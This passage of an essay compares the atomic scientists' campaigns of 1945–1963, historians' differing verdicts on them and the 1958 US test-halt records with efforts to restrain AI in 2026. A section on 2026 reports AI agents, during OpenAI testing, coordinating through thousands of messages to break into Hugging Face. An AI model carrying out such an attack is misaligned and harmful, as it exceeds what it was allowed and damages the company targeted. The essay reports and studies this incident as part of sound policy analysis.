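| International control, 1945–1946 | Yes, at Hiroshima | Not in Washington, but Stalin had a bomb programme | The United States for a time, but not the Soviet Union |
| Advice against the hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Yes, in the Soviet test | Yes | Nobody with the power to decide |
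| Test ban, 1963 | Yes, through fallout and the missile crisis | Yes | Both superpowers, in part |
| Pause in DNA experiments, 1974 | No | Not firmly | Biologists |

In these cases, scientists sometimes restrained themselves before a demonstration, while governments accepted restraint only after a shock. Seven famous cases cannot establish a rule, but the difference makes sense because a government has to consider rivals who may not follow its example. Roosevelt did set up a committee on uranium in response to Einstein's 1939 letter. However, the letter warned of a weapon Germany might build first, and Grace found that the committee did not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American project.

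### The agent incidents of 2026

Most warnings about AI, like Bohr's about the bomb, came before any catastrophe. An incident in July 2026 came closer to demonstrating the danger. During testing by OpenAI, AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Denver7, a Colorado television station, reported that hundreds of agents had exchanged thousands of messages and coordinated the attack.

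OpenAI paused training in August. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, and Trump signed the voluntary accord with AI companies. That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

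Denver7 connects the executives' statements with both the attacks and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so the statements cannot be attributed to the incidents alone. OpenAI's August pause is the clearest effect of the incidents, because it came before Coxon resigned.

What the agents did is closer to the fishing boat incident of 1954 than to Hiroshima. It showed that a danger many people had considered speculative was real, but it did nothing like the damage of an atomic bomb. Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at MSU Denver, told the station that people would probably need a far more significant "flashpoint" before they acted. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by early December, which fits his view, though Congress is often slow for other reasons.

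Waiting for a larger shock could be a mistake, because powerful interests already support AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI is a major economic technology, whereas the economic value of atomic energy was unclear in the 1940s. They add that extra nuclear weapons bring a country little advantage once it can survive an attack and strike back, but see no obvious point at which AI stops adding to a country's power. Governments may therefore find limits on AI harder to accept as time passes. A larger shock could also speed up the race, as the Soviet test did in 1949, especially if Americans blamed China for it.

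### How long there is to act

Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams. Wang wrote in November that people's actions over the next year would greatly affect the future. LeCun, by contrast, expects gradual progress, and the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says there is no risk that superintelligence is coming.

If Hinton is right, researchers should press now for measures already drafted. Congress took ten months to pass the Atomic Energy Act, even with Hiroshima fresh in people's minds. The test ban came five years after the Geneva experts' meeting. A year might be enough to pass a law or get promises from companies, but probably not to negotiate a detailed treaty with China.

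If dangerous AI is ten or twenty years away, an all-out campaign now has two disadvantages. It may not last, since the atomic scientists' movement had more or less shut down within five years, and people may listen less to the next warning if a deadline passes without disaster. Researchers could spend the time gathering evidence and getting to know scientists in rival countries, then press hardest after a serious incident. But waiting would also give companies and armies longer to come to depend on AI.

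Hinton's estimate will be hard to check because he was saying how soon it might be too late to act, so a year without a catastrophe would not prove him wrong. Researchers can still look for measures that make sense under either forecast. A duty to report serious incidents would be useful whether the danger is one year away or twenty, but an immediate pause is much harder to justify if it is twenty.

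### When a demonstration could be irreversible

Waiting for a demonstration makes sense only if people can recover from it. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life. AI Impacts notes that they could not test this, because a bad result would have left no survivors. They relied on calculations, which reassured them. The writer Pearl Buck recalled Arthur Compton telling her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied there had ever been such a probability and said ignition was simply impossible.

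In one survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts cites, the median respondent put the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Even 5 per cent is more than 16,000 times Compton's reported limit. The comparison is rough because AI researchers, unlike the physicists, have no agreed way to calculate their risk, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to test the risk by experiment.

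Governments may wait for a disaster before they act, even if waiting is a mistake. Researchers who accept both points could try to demonstrate the danger on a small scale, as Franck's group wanted to do with a bomb in the desert. Evaluators can let an AI system attempt an attack in a closed environment and publish the result. This method is also risky, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test.

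Another option is a temporary halt. Berg said in 2007 that the biologists had overestimated the risks, but that caution was sensible because they had no data. They could relax their rules as evidence of safety accumulated. Governments could also lift a pause in AI development that turned out to be unnecessary, though the pause would have delayed useful products. But if only some developers paused, a less careful rival might take a lead that could be hard to reverse.

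## Historians' competing verdicts

Historians disagree about how much the atomic scientists achieved, partly because they measure different things. Someone who looks at the laws Congress passed in 1946 will rate the scientists more highly than someone who looks at the arsenals both superpowers later built.

### The campaign of 1945–1947

Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965) follows the movement through its two most active years, using archives and interviews to reconstruct what the scientists argued about. In The Atlantic, Hansen draws on the book and concludes that the scientists "acquitted themselves well". But Smith's account stops in 1947, when the civilian commission took over from the Army and before most of the loyalty cases. Interviews with campaigners are also better evidence of what they wanted than of why senators and presidents agreed with them.

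Drueding credits the scientists with the same legislative successes but pays more attention to how the movement ended. In the summer of 1946 the National Committee for Atomic Information, one of the movement's educational groups, fired its head, Daniel Melcher. The committee denied that politics was the reason, but Drueding concludes from FBI documents that it wanted to remove a possible Communist influence. Later the movement told members in memos to separate their political opinions explicitly from scientific facts. This was a large retreat for scientists who had at first claimed authority over atomic policy as well as physics.

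Jessica Wang's verdict is harsher than Smith's. She argues that scientists lost their influence on security policy when they moved from public campaigning to private negotiation. The two verdicts can both be true, because the scientists could win a law in 1946 and have little influence five years later. Boyer examined the scientists' effect on American culture and thought that the fear they stirred up helped to justify rearmament, although the polls give his argument only limited support.

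### Protest as a restraint on governments

Wittner (2009) makes the largest claim for public campaigning in *Confronting the Bomb*, a short version of his three-volume history of the worldwide disarmament movement. He used the files of peace organisations, formerly secret government records, and interviews with activists and officials. According to the Wilson Center's report of a talk he gave, also titled *Confronting the Bomb*, he considers public opinion, driven by the disarmament movement, "the critical factor" in governments' decisions to limit or give up nuclear weapons.

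Wittner identifies three waves of protest, in the 1940s, around 1960, and in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and finds that governments did more about arms control during each. He had campaigned against the bomb and began his research thinking that the campaigns had failed. In *Peace Through Protest?*, a review of his book, Bone says that government archives changed Wittner's mind. This change of mind makes his conclusion more convincing, though a former campaigner would also be glad to reach it.

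Waves of protest and arms control could coincide without one causing the other. For example, the new missiles and Reagan's rhetoric that alarmed protesters in the early 1980s could also have given diplomats reasons to negotiate. Wittner's case is weakest for the first wave. He credits public pressure with Truman's decision to pursue the Baruch Plan, but senior officials already had their own reasons for wanting international control.

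Two commentators at the talk accepted that protest mattered but thought Wittner had overstated its effect. David Patterson, who had edited the State Department's historical documents, called protest one of several important influences on leaders who were mostly pragmatic. Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, said that he and his colleagues responded to the movement every day, but that officials had wide latitude and could influence public opinion too. He cited Reagan's offer to eliminate all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The administration expected the Soviets to refuse, and hoped the offer would win public support for putting new American missiles in Europe.

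Riveles's example supports Wittner's argument more than it seems to. Without the protests, Reagan would have had less need to make the offer, and in 1987 he and Gorbachev signed an agreement on these missiles.

### Advisers who served the state

In *Redefining Science* (2016), Paul Rubinson judges scientists by whether they brought about disarmament, and concludes that the American government withstood their pressure. He treats Oppenheimer's 1954 hearing as an ultimatum to other scientists. The government still wanted their advice, but only on technical questions, and it dismissed moral objections to nuclear weapons as emotional and unscientific. Many scientists who opposed the arms race then kept to technical arguments. By the 1980s, grassroots protesters were making the moral case that most scientists had abandoned.

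The memos Drueding found suggest that this narrowing began before 1954 and that scientists imposed part of it on themselves. Rubinson also points out that scientists stood to gain from describing the bomb as a turning point in history, because it made their claim to a role in policy seem natural. Critics who accuse AI researchers of hype make a similar point, but the scientists of 1945 were right that the bomb was important.

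Benjamin Wilson is more suspicious of the advisers' motives. *Strange stability* (Wilson, 2025) examines strategic stability, a condition in which neither superpower would strike first because the other could always retaliate. In the usual account, independent scientists discovered this principle and used it to restrain the military. Wilson told the Harvard Gazette in *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025) that strategists wanted to protect American missiles from attack before they had the theory, and that they then applied it inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. He says they represented weapons contractors and other powerful institutions, and always argued for more weapons research.

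These advisers rejected disarmament because nobody could verify it and because the first country to rearm would have a great advantage. Wilson observes that this argument was very convenient for the organisations they represented, which is true but does not make it wrong. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had also worried about verification in 1946, while recommending that the United States eventually give up its bombs.

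Wilson's most surprising example is Bethe and Garwin's 1968 article, which became a model for scientists who oppose their own government's weapons. Matias (2026) recounts in *Strange Stability*, an essay applying Wilson's book to AI, that the draft they sent to *Scientific American* supported missile defence and that the editors steered them towards opposing it. Both men also had contracts with weapons makers at the time. The physics was sound, but if Wilson is right, the article is weaker evidence that they acted from conscience than its admirers thought, and the editors deserve some of the credit.

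Rubinson and Wilson agree that advisers helped keep disarmament off the agenda, but they explain it differently. In Rubinson's account, scientists gave up their broader objections to keep their access to government. Wilson thinks many shared interests with the weapons programmes from the beginning. Historians could test Wilson's explanation by comparing advisers who had contracts with those who did not. If both groups gave similar advice, money explains less than Wilson suggests, and government pressure or honest agreement explains more.

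### The decision to stop nuclear tests in 1958

Wittner credits protest with the halt in American nuclear testing that began in 1958. Officials argued about the halt in secret for months, and readers can check the reasons they gave one another in the published records.

Advice from inside the government had already influenced Eisenhower, but not enough to settle the question of a test ban. According to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, part of the source notes to Gregg Herken's book *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Eisenhower said in an August 1956 conversation with Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, that the United States could accept a test ban because Rabi had told him that American weapons were better than Soviet ones. In October 1957 Rabi told Eisenhower that it had been a great mistake to accept Teller's and Lawrence's views, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference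 With the President* (1957). But Eisenhower did not want to overrule the AEC, and the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes the issue as stalemated until 1958.

In late March 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggested that Eisenhower announce a two-year halt to nuclear testing after that summer's tests. He expected the Soviets to stop testing within days, which would make the United States look bad abroad. According to *Memorandum of Conversation with the President* (Dulles), Strauss, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all strongly opposed the idea, and the group dropped it. The list of those present included no science adviser.

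That same month Eisenhower said privately that world opinion could do more than the new nuclear weapons to make the United States follow certain policies. The remark, which Bone quotes from Wittner's book, is strong evidence that world opinion worried Eisenhower. Yet he did not act on Secretary of State Dulles's proposal in March, even though Dulles had based it on world opinion.

The Soviets announced their halt to nuclear testing at the end of March. By 26 April PSAC, the White House committee of scientists, had concluded that an inspected halt after the summer tests would be in the military interest of the United States. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) encloses a record of a meeting that day at which James Killian, the president's science adviser, explained why. The United States would still be ahead in warheads, and the committee doubted that the country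 needed five more years of testing for marginal improvements. Strauss and Quarles disagreed. Dulles asked whether better weapons were worth "moral isolation" and warned that the country might lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies if it did not soon show that it wanted to reduce arms.

In July, Dulles and Eisenhower discussed the growing foreign pressure. Eisenhower was inclined to let the AEC add any tests it really needed to the current series, because a political decision would probably come soon (Greene, 1958, *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*).

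In early August, while experts were still meeting in Geneva to discuss how to monitor a ban, Dulles told officials that he would have to recommend a conditional halt, although he would have preferred testing to continue. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* also shows Quarles giving way. He thought joining the Geneva talks had committed the government to a halt if the experts could agree on inspection. Killian said the problem was no longer radiation but the position the talks had put the United States in. John McCone, the AEC's new chairman, still objected that the laboratories had to finish defensive weapons. Later that month Eisenhower and his advisers were discussing when to announce the halt, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*.

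The records support Wittner on one important point. Dulles argued against his own preference and the military, so the reason he gave, opinion abroad, was probably his real one. If foreign opinion had not worried him, he would have had little reason to propose a halt, and PSAC would have had to overcome the AEC and the Defense Department without his help.

But Dulles was worried about foreign governments and voters, especially in Japan, India, Britain and West Germany. In the March, April and August meetings, nobody mentioned an American protest group or Pauling's petition from the previous year. Scientists' findings about radiation did matter, though. One official predicted in April that a coming United Nations report would be overwhelmingly reassuring, but that a sentence or two about genetic danger would get all the headlines. In August Dulles cited the report's publication that Sunday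 as a reason to hurry.

The sceptics are right that opinion alone was not enough. Dulles had made the same argument in March and failed. By August the Soviets had stopped testing, PSAC had made a military case for a halt, and the Geneva experts were close to agreeing that monitoring could work. Congress had also changed the law so that the United States could share more weapons information with Britain, which had been reluctant to stop testing without it.

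Officials also had considerable freedom in how they responded, as Riveles said of his own time. In April two of Dulles's advisers wanted to announce a testing halt early to reduce pressure for a summit with the Soviets. In August Quarles wanted to keep testing bombs too small for monitors to detect, and Killian pointed out that this would let the laboratories continue useful work. Dulles preferred a two-year halt to a three-year one, partly to keep people from leaving the laboratories.

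These remarks fit Wilson's account of advisers who protected weapons research. But Killian's committee had also questioned whether the United States needed more tests, which is hard to reconcile with Wilson's claim that such advisers always wanted more development. In this case opinion abroad was probably necessary, and advice from inside the government helped turn it into a decision. Wittner's phrase "critical factor" is too strong for one of several necessary causes.

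### What AI researchers could take from each verdict

Most of these historians were not giving advice, and Wilson says that he was not. The last column of the table is therefore mostly inferred from their conclusions.

| Historian | Yardstick | Advice for AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Smith, as Hansen uses her | What scientists did and won in 1945–1947 | Organise, and help lawmakers write the rules |
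| Boyer | Effect on American culture | Avoid relying on fear |
| Wittner | Limits that governments accepted | Build public pressure, including abroad |
| Jessica Wang | Lasting influence on security policy | Protect dissenters and keep arguing in public |
| Rubinson | Progress towards disarmament | Keep making moral arguments, even at some cost in access |
| Wilson | Whose interests the advice served | Stay independent and disclose who pays you |

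The records of 1958 also suggest seeking a post in government, because Killian's committee had an effect that an outside group could not easily have had. This is hard to combine with Wittner's advice, because officials may stop consulting an adviser who campaigns against them. Eisenhower had Rabi's advice in 1956 and 1957 and did not act, and Dulles's appeal to world opinion in March 1958 also failed. The case therefore supports having some researchers inside government and others outside, but it is only one case.

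For AI, the internal records of the White House accord of September 2026 would help show what led to it. If officials drafted its terms before Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay, private lobbying or the incidents at OpenAI probably mattered more than the public warnings. If they started drafting afterwards, the case that public pressure mattered would be stronger. Historians waited decades to read Eisenhower's papers, but a congressional committee could ask for the accord's records much sooner.

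Boyer's advice to avoid fear also conflicts with Wittner's, because fear of fallout helped produce the pressure that worried Dulles. American officials thought the health risk from testing was small, but they had to respond to the fear anyway. A government could address this fear at once by stopping its tests, whereas the general dread of 1946 had no such remedy. Boyer's warning may therefore apply mainly to campaigns that frighten people without giving them anything specific to demand.

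Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen people a warning about AI, either alone or with a specific bill, and counting how many contact their representatives. They would also need to check what happens after the bill passes. Wittner himself thinks the disarmament movement's success weakened it after 1963, because the partial test ban convinced many supporters that they had won or were winning.

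Wilson's verdict is a reason to distrust advisers with a financial interest in AI, but the people with the most relevant knowledge often work for AI companies. Matias wants governments, universities and auditing firms to employ independent evaluators in stable jobs, as they do for medicines and cars. He admits that researchers like him would benefit financially. He also warns that "safety" and "alignment" (making an AI system do what people intend) could become as elastic as "stability" was, letting companies define them to suit themselves.

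Requiring evaluators to publish their shares and contracts would help to show how much independence matters, because anyone could compare what shareholders and non-shareholders recommended about the same model. If their recommendations differed little, that would suggest that governments can safely use company experts. If shareholders were consistently more lenient, governments should pay for their own evaluators, even if the new evaluators knew less at first.

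Rubinson's verdict raises a harder choice for a researcher who already advises a government. In March 1958 a panel chaired by Bethe studied only whether monitors could detect tests and what each country would lose technically by stopping, according to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*. PSAC's later advice was broader, but it too rested on military and technical grounds. Keeping to those grounds worked partly because Dulles was making the moral and political case himself. An AI researcher who keeps to technical findings is relying on someone powerful to make that case. That would be risky in Washington in late 2026, because the president opposes anything that would control or stifle AI.

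Protecting dissenters is compatible with all the other advice. It makes public campaigning less risky for researchers who need their jobs, and it lets advisers tell officials unwelcome things without expecting to lose access to them.
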